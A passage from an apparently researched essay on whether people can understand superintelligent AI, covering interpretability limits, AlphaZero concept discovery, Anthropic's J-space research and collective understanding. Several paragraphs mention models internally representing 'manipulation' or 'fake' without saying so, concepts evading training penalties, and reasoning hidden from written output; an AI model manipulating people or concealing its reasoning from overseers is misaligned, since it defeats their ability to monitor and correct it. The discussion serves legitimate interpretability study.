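However, someone could understand intelligence in general without understanding a particular intelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with fire, which chemists understand and can control, though nobody can predict which splinter of a burning log will become the first ember to drift away. They doubt that a system like ChatGPT has a short and complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour may be scattered over a thousand places in the network. They think such a system could remain hard to understand after decades of study, so they advise against building a superintelligence out of anything like it.

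### In principle and in the time available

The optimists and the pessimists disagree less than they appear to. Deutsch claims that people could understand anything given enough memory and time. Yudkowsky and Soares invite the reader to imagine the science of a million years from now, and say that humanity today is nowhere near having the knowledge it needs. Yampolskiy compares people with simple automata that cannot recognise the languages more powerful machines can, but he admits that humans belong to the weaker class only in practice, and would not "given infinite time". All of them could accept that no known law prevents people from understanding a superintelligence, and that people may still fail to understand one before they have to decide whether to switch it on. Researchers needed years to work out how small networks add, and a science that takes a century to mature would come too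 late for anyone who has to make that decision soon.

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), Xiu Li, a researcher at ByteDance, tries to ground the barrier in physics. Li starts from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, proportional to the temperature. A brain has a limited supply of power and has to get rid of its heat, so it can process only so many bits in a given time. Li turns this limit into a bound B on the Kolmogorov complexity of a single step of thought. Everything a mind can take in as a single step lies within its "intelligence horizon". A superintelligence with a much larger B would grasp as one fact what a human could experience only as a long, opaque process. People could then check that its plans succeed without ever knowing why, a condition Li calls "Check-but-never-Know".

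In 2016, the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but later came to see it as decisive. According to Li, the reasons for such moves are physically inaccessible to us.

The physics doesn't support this. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules a bit, so the 20 watts that a human brain uses is enough to erase roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a large model's weights take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, the bound would let a person absorb them hundreds of millions of times a second. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits a second. Something else certainly limits human understanding long before the heat of erasing bits does. Li introduces the bound as a postulate, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

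Even if B were small enough to matter, it would apply to single steps. Li accepts that a person can understand a complicated move by breaking it into a chain of steps, each within the bound, and that this fails only if the strategy is irreducible. The dispute is over whether superhuman strategies are irreducible, and a move that experts learned to appreciate afterwards is weak evidence that they are. Li also maintains that interpretability for a fixed observer must decrease as a system's predictions approach perfection. But the adding network became easier to interpret as it grew more accurate, since it got new sums right only as it came to rely on its short procedure.

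### Skills people cannot explain

A last argument for pessimism starts from how badly people understand themselves. As Polanyi put it, we know more than we can tell. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers commentary, describe a driver who chooses one parking space over the one next to it and cannot say why, because too many small influences, most of them unconscious, went into the choice. They argue that if people struggle to explain their own decisions, it is ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of how a similarly complex machine reasons. Yampolskiy goes further and cites experiments on split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains, and the patients readily make up reasons for what they have just done. He takes this as support for the view that every sufficiently complex intelligence is unexplainable.

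The examples show that introspection is unreliable. The driver has no access to her own neurons and has to guess at her reasons much as a bystander would. Nobody can feel how their own liver works, but physiologists can explain livers rather well. Similarly, the split-brain experiments give us good reason to distrust a system's account of itself, including a chatbot's description of its own motives. Studying a system from outside can still work, since the experimenters knew why the patients had acted as they did.

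A neural network is also far easier for an outside researcher to study than a brain, because she can record and alter its every state. On the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares mention patients with amnesia who repeat the same joke word for word. They take this as a sign that a stable calculation, which somebody might one day trace, produces the joke. In people, such repetition depends on a rare illness, but a researcher can return a network to exactly the same state as often as she likes, silence one neuron, and see whether the joke changes. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not deny this. They recommend representation engineering, a top-down method that strengthens or suppresses patterns in a model's activity, for example to make the model more honest. They dispute the expectation that the detailed reasoning can be spelled out, and Hinton's remark about pedestrians still supports them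 on that point. Even a perfect recording of a network that recognises pedestrians may not reveal a simple rule, because the network may not use one.

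## Whether capable systems use concepts people cannot learn

Nanda and colleagues could understand the adding network because they knew trigonometry. Someone who had never learned about sines and cosines could have studied the same weights for years without recognising the procedure. People can understand even a short procedure only if they have, or can learn, the concepts it uses. A superintelligence might use concepts that nobody has yet, or that nobody could ever learn.

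### Missing concepts and alien ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use two sets to describe the problem. C_M contains the concepts that a machine can use, and C_H contains those that the person interpreting it understands. If C_H includes all of C_M, the person can immediately grasp every concept the machine relies on. Otherwise, she lacks the concepts in C_M \ C_H, though she may be able to learn many of them with effort and a good explanation, as a medical student learns to hear a heart murmur. But C_M \ C_H may also contain a smaller set, C_A, of alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms.

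Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is that networks use few or no alien concepts for anything important. In the strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class. In the weak version, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both versions assume that people have good explanations, enough time, and notebooks and other tools, and both are closely related to Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either version and leave it to others to make both precise and then prove or refute them. They add that a convincing case against the weak version should lead mechanistic interpretability researchers to consider working on something else.

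The principle is hard to refute because it applies only to systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave undefined. A defender could answer any counterexample by putting the system in a higher class, and a superintelligence might well be the first system placed there. The word "most" is also a problem. The paper suggests one possible measure, which is how much of the variation in a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Because that measure is an average, it would hardly register rare deception.

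An experiment can show that people can learn a machine's concept, but it cannot show that nobody can. Someone who fails to learn it may have had poor examples or too little time.

### The ants' point of view

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would have options that humans could not have imagined and that human concepts describe poorly. He admits that he cannot give an example, since any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. So he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them, and writes the memoirs of several of these humans.

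In one memoir, humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies to spear them there. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards because they cannot form the concept of an anteater farm. In another memoir, humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

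Conitzer is writing about how to instruct a superintelligence, but the stories also apply to interpretability. Even if the ants could inspect the humans' plans, they could not make sense of the farms. However, in a memoir where humans may only pass on information, the humans eventually succeed in telling the ants where food and predators are, though they never manage to explain infectious disease. Some questions, such as whether a predator is near the nest, need only concepts that both sides share.

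The analogy assumes a gap as wide as the one between ants and people, but Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on directing superintelligent AI have a smaller gap in mind. Unlike ants, people can understand new combinations of concepts they already know. A reader who had never thought of an anteater farm will have understood the phrase at once, because she knew what anteaters and farms were. A superintelligence's options might likewise be new combinations of familiar things. The combinations might be too large for anyone to keep in mind, but people could still learn the concepts in them. The analogy would show that some concepts are beyond people only if there were another step above us like the one that separates us from ants, and the memoirs assume that there is.

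### Looking for new concepts in a chess program

Chess offers a more direct test, because machines have played it better than people for decades and centuries of human games give a fair record of what people know. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Many of these concepts became predictable around the stage of training when the program's knowledge of openings was developing quickly. Training did not reward human-like play, so the most likely explanation is that the game itself makes these concepts useful to any good player.

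This evidence is weaker than it may look. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a network represents something only if its activations carry the information, the network uses that information, and an experimenter can make the network mistake one thing for another by altering the activations. Predicting a concept from the activations satisfies only the first condition. The human concepts may also have been just a stage in AlphaZero's training, since it went on improving until it was far stronger than any person and may have picked up other concepts as it did so.

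In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for these later concepts. They started with positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because what the program learned late in training should matter most there. AlphaZero chooses its moves using both its network and a search through possible continuations. For each position, they compared the continuation that the program rated best with weaker ones that it had examined and rejected.

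They reasoned that if a concept lies behind the program's choice, the activations along the better line should contain more of it. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, with one number for each neuron in a layer. Multiplying these numbers by the activations z at step t and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They then required that

v · z_t (better line) ≥ v · z_t (worse line) for every step t

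and reversed the inequality for plans whose purpose is to avoid something. Of all the lists that met the condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and so removes irrelevant detail.

This method produces many candidates. Some stand for ideas that players already know, and others apply to only one position. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept was teachable. They found positions that exemplified the concept and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For those that passed, training on a few examples brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken between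 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of training by self-play.

A further filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and recorded the activations. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than two in a hundred survived both filters. The activations also gave some reason to think that new concepts existed. In one late layer, they varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in human games (728 directions against 730), so the difference arises inside the network.

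However, the novelty test compares games, and a player may know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it. Finding out whether the concepts were new to people therefore required testing people.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four top chess players who have all held a world championship title. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The players received no name or description for any concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

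| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. White can bring a bishop to e3, a natural square, as the grandmaster who faced the puzzle did. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3 anyway, so Black seems to have gained a free pawn move. But the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and in the main line White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White then continues developing pieces and stands better, but would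 be losing if the pawn were still on h7. A grandmaster described the plan in another puzzle for the same concept as "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

The result is encouraging, but the study is very small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, though even then the gain is unlikely to be pure luck. A more serious problem is that the cause of the gain is unclear. Schut and colleagues concede that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although world champions routinely look for such moves. Training the AlphaZero student on examples of one concept also improved its play in random positions,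 and by more than training on random positions did, so the examples may simply be very instructive chess. The researchers could not make the same comparison for the grandmasters, because they had no group who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions.

It is also unclear what the players understood. Schut and colleagues find these concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and they admit that it may not be obvious what the two puzzles they print for one concept have in common. A player who solves more of the puzzles has understood the concept in the sense that she can use it, but she may still be unable to say what it is. Being able to use it is enough for winning at chess, but a safety investigator would want more, because she has to tell others what a system is doing and why it worries her.

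The filters also limit what can be learned from the experiment about alien concepts. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another program could learn quickly, so the players never saw those that were hard to teach. This student program had the same architecture as its teacher and had gone through the early part of the same training, which may have helped it learn the concepts far more easily than a human would. But many of the 97.6 per cent of concepts that failed were probably useless or already familiar, so failing does not show that a concept is alien. The method also looks only for concepts that a single direction in the activations can represent, and it would miss any that the network stores in a more complex way.

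The experiment is evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has learned beyond them. Most of the concepts shown to the players seem to have been at least partly learnable from a handful of examples within a fixed time. Schut and colleagues mapped how one of the new concepts related to concepts that humans had already labelled, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies an idea and how it combines several, and that it gives less weight than people do to how many pieces it has. If so, the main thing the players lacked was a readiness to use familiar ideas in unfamiliar situations.

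AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol is the best-known example of knowledge that a machine had and people did not. By itself, it is weak evidence about whether people can learn such knowledge, because a commentator who has seen how the game ended can appreciate the move without being able to find the next one like it. The grandmasters had to find good moves in positions they had never seen, which is much stronger evidence of learning. Human players may also be learning from AlphaZero outside the laboratory. Schut and colleagues mention *Game Changer*, a book that analyses motifs common in AlphaZero's play, and say that researchers have begun to ask whether human players are adopting them.

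### New words

People usually deal with an unfamiliar concept by naming it. Schut and colleagues say that any description of a machine's concept in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, because existing words are tied to those ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite when defining the two sets of concepts, make the point in the title of their 2025 paper, *We can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary*.

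Giving a concept a new name does not make people understand it. The grandmasters would have solved no more puzzles if Schut and colleagues had named the plan with the bishop and the queen. But a name lets people collect examples under one heading, argue about borderline cases and build further ideas on the concept. This is how "entropy" and "gene" became working vocabulary for people who could not have invented either. A new name also keeps researchers from forcing a machine's concept into the nearest human one. When researchers took one feature to mean "God", the English word made it look more familiar than it was. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the feature turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text of all kinds, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to the subject.

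### The part of a language model that has words

Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn from text that people wrote, so we would expect them to share more of our concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this by describing a small part of the activity in Anthropic's Claude models, called the J-space, that corresponds closely to words the models are ready to use.

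Gurnee and colleagues find it by asking what a small change in the activations at one layer would do to the model's later output. For a layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations of that layer at position t in the text, and h(final, t′) for those of the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how strongly the one affects the other. They average over many positions and a thousand different texts, so that what remains is the model's general readiness to say something and not its use in one particular sentence. Combining J_ℓ with the model's own last step, which converts activations into scores for words, gives one direction in the activations for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The J-space consists of the patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can make up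 between them.

These patterns affect the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This meets the stricter conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi set, because changing the representation produced the corresponding mistake. The J-space also contains things that never appear in the output. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about an old painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space. In safety tests, words that would be useful to an investigator, such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "fake", appeared there when the model had written nothing of the kind.

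But the J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. To see what the rest contributes, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space patterns. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and find a passage that answered a question. Anthropic says in its account of the research that Claude also still conversed normally. The model did lose the ability to reason silently in several steps, and its accuracy on questions that required this fell almost to zero under heavy suppression.

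Most of what lies outside the J-space therefore seems to be routine. An analysis of features also suggested this, since those outside the J-space mainly handled grammar and bookkeeping. One experiment shows that such activity can involve human concepts. The model correctly continued a passage that called for a past-tense verb, but "past" did not appear in the J-space unless someone had asked when the events took place. The model used the concept without representing the word there, much as a fluent speaker uses the past tense without thinking of the word "past".

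The J-space's small share of the variation is also a reason for caution about the weak version of Explanatory Optimism. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the part outside. Swapping the part inside for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the part outside. An explanation could account for over nine tenths of the variation and still miss what determines the answer. An explanation of the J-space alone could also miss something outside it that matters for safety.

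The method could not have found an alien concept in any case, because it looks for directions that correspond to entries in the model's vocabulary and has no label for a concept without a word. Even familiar concepts that take several words to express are a problem for the basic version. An alien concept might not appear at all, or it might appear as an odd mixture of words that researchers would have trouble telling from noise. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the model was given the raw sequence of a protein, and the protein's biological function appeared in the J-space. That function has an ordinary human name, but the patterns in the sequence that the model used to identify it may not.

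### Human text and reinforcement learning

Human text and the world itself could both keep a machine's concepts close to ours. Training on human text makes a language model use our words and, to some extent, our ways of dividing up the world. AlphaZero learned human chess concepts without training on human games, presumably because any good player needs them. The world's influence should be more durable than that of text, since it does not depend on how developers train a system. But it works only where there is one good way to divide up a problem, and AlphaZero also found ideas that were absent from human games.

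AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Developers now train language models this way too, after the models have learned from text. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results whether or not people can follow the concepts behind them. The more of a system's ability comes from trial and error, the less reason there is to expect its concepts to be ones people have written about. This worry is plausible, but the chess experiment shows only that such training can lead to concepts missing from the human record, not that people can't learn them.

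Training can also have the opposite effect. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" began to appear in its J-space. When the researchers removed these patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. Training a model to state principles can evidently affect the concepts it uses even when it isn't stating them. But Astral Codex Ten points out that if developers penalise a model during training for a pattern that stands for some concept, the concept may just move to a different pattern. It would be as human as before, but researchers would have lost track of it.

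The same issue arises with the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. People can read this reasoning without special instruments, and the model can make real use of it. With its J-space suppressed, Claude did considerably better on school mathematics problems if it could write down the steps, which suggests that writing them down replaced work it would otherwise have had to do internally. A system that needs written steps has to put at least some of its thinking where people can see it. However, the model that calculated 3² − 2 while copying a sentence left no sign of the calculation in its output, and a more capable model may be able to do longer calculations without writing them down. If training rewards only the final answer, the written steps also need not remain in plain English, since a private shorthand would work equally well as long as the model could use it.

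A variation on the grandmaster study could show whether reinforcement learning makes a model's concepts harder for people to learn. Researchers could extract concepts from a language model before and after a long period of such training, in a field where the model outperforms human experts, and test which set the experts learn more easily. They would need a control group, which the original study lacked, and should include some concepts that another machine had failed to learn.

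## When a group understands what no member does

The four grandmasters in the chess study each had to learn a whole concept alone, but researchers studying a superintelligence would divide the system among themselves. Woodside and Hendrycks object that expecting such a group to understand the whole system would commit the fallacy of composition.

### What carries over from parts to a whole

Some inferences from parts to a whole are good. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. But a chair can still be expensive when all its parts are cheap. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *The fallacies of composition and division* gives the example of a Rietveld design chair, which costs a lot although its material does not.

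The two inferences have the same form, so the difference must lie in the properties, which van Eemeren and Grootendorst classify in two ways. The first is whether a property is absolute or relative. An absolute property, such as being made of cotton, doesn't depend on a comparison with anything else. A relative property does, though the comparison is often hidden, as when we call a mouse big and mean big for a mouse. The second is whether a property depends on structure, that is, on how the parts fit together. Being edible depends on structure, because a pile of edible ingredients is not yet a meal.

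| | Independent of structure | Dependent on structure |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | white, wooden, iron | triangular, edible, poisonous |
| Relative | heavy, small, light | good, strong, poor |

In their view, only properties that are both absolute and independent of structure carry over from the parts to the whole. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but table salt, which is made only of them, is not. Four triangles can form a larger triangle or a rectangle. An agricultural machine built entirely of light aluminium parts is still heavy.

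Being understood fails on both counts. The standard for understanding a part differs from the standard for understanding the whole, much as it does for a world-class footballer and a world-class team. Understanding also depends on structure, since someone who could say what every engine part on a garage floor does might have no idea how to put the engine back together.

The rule is a little too strict, however. "Weighs more than a kilogram" is relative by this definition because it compares a thing with a standard, yet a machine whose parts all weigh more than a kilogram must weigh more than a kilogram too. Failing the test is therefore a reason to distrust an inference, but it does not prove the inference invalid. Woodside and Hendrycks are still right that this inference is invalid, as a counterexample shows. Suppose one person has heard only the beginning of a joke and another only the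 punchline. Each understands every word she heard, but they don't get the joke, either individually or as a pair.

But if the two people talk to each other, they will get the joke in a few seconds. Each of them will then understand all of it, whereas nobody could understand all of a superintelligence if the premises about size are right. The harder question is whether a group can understand something that no member ever understands alone.

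The sentence about composition in the 2022 post combines two inferences, one from a system's components to the system and one from a group's members to the group. Either can fail without the other. A watchmaker working alone may know every wheel in a watch and not see how the wheels drive the hands, and the members of a committee may all understand a problem but be unable to agree on a statement of their view. The first inference depends on the machine, because a neural network's parts may interact too much for people to study them separately. The second depends on whether people can combine what they understand, and much of the evidence on that has nothing to do with AI.

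### Theories of group understanding

People often say that a laboratory understands a disease, or that a committee understands a problem. This may be only a figure of speech, a view that Boyd (2021) calls nihilism in *Group Understanding*. Boyd thinks it is more than a figure of speech, because groups do things we would take as signs of understanding in a person. A laboratory can explain why a drug works and apply the explanation to a related problem, and people consult it as an expert.

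On the simplest positive account, called summative, a group understands something if all or most of its members do. This would not help with a superintelligence, since by assumption no member understands the whole, and it is problematic even for ordinary groups. Boyd imagines two historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about the main cause of the fall of Rome. Celine thinks it was invasion, and Tamika thinks it was corruption. In the example both causes were real and either would have been enough, so each historian partly understands what happened. But anyone who asked the pair for an explanation would get two conflicting answers, so Boyd concludes that the pair does not understand it.

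Counting members' votes can also give two results for the same group. In a puzzle Boyd adapts from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the full explanation of an event involves two reasons. Ann accepts only one, Ben accepts only the other, and Carla accepts both. If they vote on each reason separately, both reasons win by two to one, and the group has the full explanation. If they vote on the full explanation, it loses by two to one, because only Carla accepts it. Neither procedure is obviously right.

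Other accounts allow a group's state to differ from its members' states. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members openly commit themselves to accepting it together, even if none of them privately believes it. Critics object that people can accept a statement at will and for reasons unrelated to its truth, but can't believe it that way. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, illustrates the problem with the oil company BP. If BP lied when it said that the dispersants used on an oil spill were safe, it must have believed that they were unsafe. But if public commitment were enough for belief, BP would have been sincere. Group lies are central to Jennifer Lackey's work on groups, and they also matter for AI, since a company might publicly commit itself to the claim that it understands its model.

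Alexander Bird goes further than most by holding, in Boyd's summary, that the scientific community can know something that none of the relevant scientists knows or even believes. This may be acceptable for knowledge, if knowledge is whatever the scientific literature contains, but it is hard to accept for understanding, because nobody can use a forgotten paper to answer a question until somebody finds and reads it. Kallestrup takes an intermediate position in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, holding that some but not all of a group's knowledge goes beyond what its members know.

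One can also accept that groups think together but deny that they know anything. On this view, many people and instruments produce a piece of scientific knowledge, but only individuals possess it. *Do Scientific Communities Understand* treats communities' understanding as a kind of fiction, and then has to answer the objection that this still amounts to believing in collective understanding. Boyd responds to the distinction between producing and possessing by arguing that if a group has produced understanding that no member has, the group must have it. But this assumes that someone or something must have it. Perhaps the group has produced only a set of partial understandings and a good result.

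Boyd's own account starts from the common idea that understanding something means grasping how it relates to the reasons for it. To explain how a group can grasp something, Boyd describes four friends pulling a man out of a river with a rope. None of them could hold the rope alone, but together they have a firm grip on it and can steer him around obstacles. Similarly, a group grasps an explanation if the explanation is present somewhere in the group and the members rely on one another, knowing that they share a goal none of them could reach alone. This reliance has to be mutual, so if one student does a whole group project, the group doesn't understand the subject even though that student does.

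Two imaginary garages with equally skilled specialists illustrate the account. In one, the mechanics trust one another and pass the car on when they finish their part, while in the other they distrust one another and keep repeating one another's checks. A combination of faults in a car's brakes and wheel alignment might cause an odd noise. Both garages may get rid of the noise, but Boyd thinks only the trusting one could tell the owner what caused it, because its mechanics talk to one another.

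The example is better evidence that a group needs communication than that it needs trust. Mechanics who trusted one another completely but never spoke would also miss a fault that lay between two specialities. The double-checking that slows down the second garage is useful when mistakes have serious consequences. Boyd's amended requirement, that members rely on their own team and the teams rely on one another, is more plausible for large organisations.

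Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, treats understanding a subject as having enough of the abilities that go with it, such as explaining it in different words, recovering from a setback, applying it in practice and working out what would have happened if things had been different. A single ability is not enough, because a student can memorise answers without understanding them. What goes on privately in someone's mind doesn't matter, since other people can judge it only by her abilities. On this account, a group doesn't need anything like a grasp of a subject to understand it.

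A group can have such abilities, but Delarivière also asks when they belong to the group and not just to its members. Delarivière's answer adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that something is an agent, whatever it consists of, if we can best explain and predict what it does by treating it as having beliefs, aims and methods. Delarivière compares two imaginary groups that do equally well in the same carefully designed exam, so the difference between them cannot lie in their answers. The group itself deserves the credit when its behaviour follows a pattern that does not map straightforwardly onto patterns in its members' behaviour.

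People who want to know whether an AI system is safe have little reason to insist on this last condition. They would do better with a group whose answers they can trace to particular members, so they can find out who made a mistake. The account in terms of abilities also helps them, because it lets them test whether a group understands a system without first deciding whether groups have minds.

### A proof that nobody has read in full

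Mathematicians have faced this problem in practice. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the same set. One element changes nothing when combined with another, every element has a partner that undoes it, and when three elements are combined in order, either neighbouring pair can be combined first. The numbers that the small network learned to add, from 0 to 112, form a group. Adding 0 changes nothing, and adding 63 undoes adding 50. Simple groups, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones in a certain way, are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of the whole numbers. The network's group is simple because 113 is prime.

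According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three broad families or is one of 26 exceptions. The best known exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use the proof of this theorem to study what a group can know. More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, whose history Alma Steingart has written. The work of the twenty at its centre lasted nearly three decades. In *Report on a Talk on the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Schievelbusch describes studying how those twenty communicated. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, proposed a 16-step plan in 1971. He later estimated that the proof filled 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 the estimate had risen to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages.

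Nobody has read all of it, and even experts who reviewed single papers sometimes gave up. Gorenstein admitted in a review that he had not read a proof by John Walter in complete detail. When an interviewer raised this in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." The mathematicians accepted such results partly because they knew and trusted the people who produced them.

As Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out, anyone can know that the theorem is true by trusting the specialists. To know the proof, someone must understand its key steps and be able to carry out most of them, and no individual meets that standard for this proof. At most a dozen people had a fairly detailed overview. But the mathematicians may have known the proof collectively, just as NASA knows how to build a space shuttle because one employee can write the software and another can make the fuel. On this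 account, the community knew the proof because each contributor understood her own part well enough to teach it, and some people at the centre knew how the parts fitted together.

The classification of finite simple groups is the best evidence that a group of people can understand something too large for any one of them, but it also shows how such a group can be wrong about itself. The mathematicians knew that the papers contained many errors, and they distinguished local errors, which an expert could repair with known methods, from errors that would change the result. But they had no systematic way to check that no simple group was missing. The story goes that when David Goldschmidt asked John Thompson, a leading contributor, to imagine that St Peter would keep him out of heaven until he found one last missing group, Thompson said he would have "no chance".

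They were confident because they thought that, with so many people working on the problem from so many sides, somebody would have noticed a serious mistake. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point out that this reasoning requires somebody who is looking for mistakes, is good at finding them, has had enough time, and is willing to report them. The report must also reach the person who relies on her. Gorenstein announced that the proof had been complete since February 1981, but the part on quasithin groups rested on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a work of about 1,000 pages, published in 2004. The theorem held, but for more than twenty years after the announcement the group had not understood one part of its own proof.

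By then the proof was also at risk of being forgotten. Gorenstein wrote in 1983 that without a coherent account it might disappear into old journals. Smith said in 2015, "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Steingart calls this "uninvention", a term first applied to nuclear weapons, which people might forget how to build. To prevent it, Gorenstein and two colleagues began a second version of the proof. They planned eleven volumes totaling 3,000 to 4,000 pages, and eight had come out by 2021. Writing things down saves results that everyone once knew and nobody had published, but not all the skill that went into them. Woodside and Hendrycks observe that if experts could easily pass on their ability to do research, committed students could always become better than their advisers.

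The mathematician Kevin Buzzard is more sceptical. He complains that the proof still seems to depend on papers that cite other papers which never appeared, and he argues that results nobody can reproduce are not science. A computer check of the proof would answer part of this complaint. But in a forum discussion among the Lean community (2024), whose members rewrite proofs in a form that computers can check, one contributor thought it hopeless for people to attempt this proof because of its length, and suggested it as a challenge for AI.

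Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's conclusion also depends on who counts as a member of the group. They assume that in 2004, when the proof was complete, every contributor understood her own part. But some contributors, including Gorenstein, had died by then. If some part had no living expert, they say, the group that knew the proof would have to include the dead. The dead may count as members of a group that knows something, but not of one that understands it in Delarivière's sense, because they cannot explain anything or repair an error. A group of only living members may have known that the theorem was true but no longer understood part of the proof.

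### Bringing a ship to anchor

The mathematicians had decades, but the group in a case that Boyd takes from Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) had to act at once. The American navy ship USS Palau had suffered a serious malfunction, and its crew had to bring it safely to anchor. Hutchins concluded that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the navigator, could have done this alone. The task required many kinds of thinking, some of it done in parallel and some of it partly outside people's heads.

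Coastal navigation shows how thinking can take place outside people's heads. One sailor measures the direction of a lighthouse, another measures the direction of a church tower, and a third draws both lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. The sailor watching the lighthouse doesn't need to know where the church is, and the one drawing the lines doesn't need to see either landmark. A third landmark provides a check. If the three lines form a large triangle instead of meeting at a point, somebody has made a mistake, even though each reading looked right to the sailor who took it.

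Boyd treats the Palau's safe arrival as evidence that the crew as a whole had the necessary knowledge. The arrival is certainly evidence that they could control the ship, but it is less clear that they understood it, since people can control a thing without being able to explain it. A navigation team is organised to answer a few long-standing questions, such as where the ship is and where it is heading, and might have no way of working out why an engine had failed.

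The sailors and the mathematicians could pass on their results in a short form that left out nothing the next person needed. A navigator can use a bearing without having seen the landmark, and a mathematician can use a theorem without having read its proof. Researchers who study a neural network may not be able to share their results this way. The mathematicians also wrote the proof themselves, so they could choose where to divide it, whereas nobody divided a trained network into parts that would be easy to study.

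### Problems that do not divide neatly

Factored cognition is AI researchers' term for a general method of dividing up thinking. Somebody breaks a hard question into smaller ones, breaks these down again, and gives each of the smallest to a person or an AI model that sees little else. Other workers then combine the answers step by step into an answer to the original question. If this worked for every question, a large enough group could answer questions about a system that no member had time to look through.

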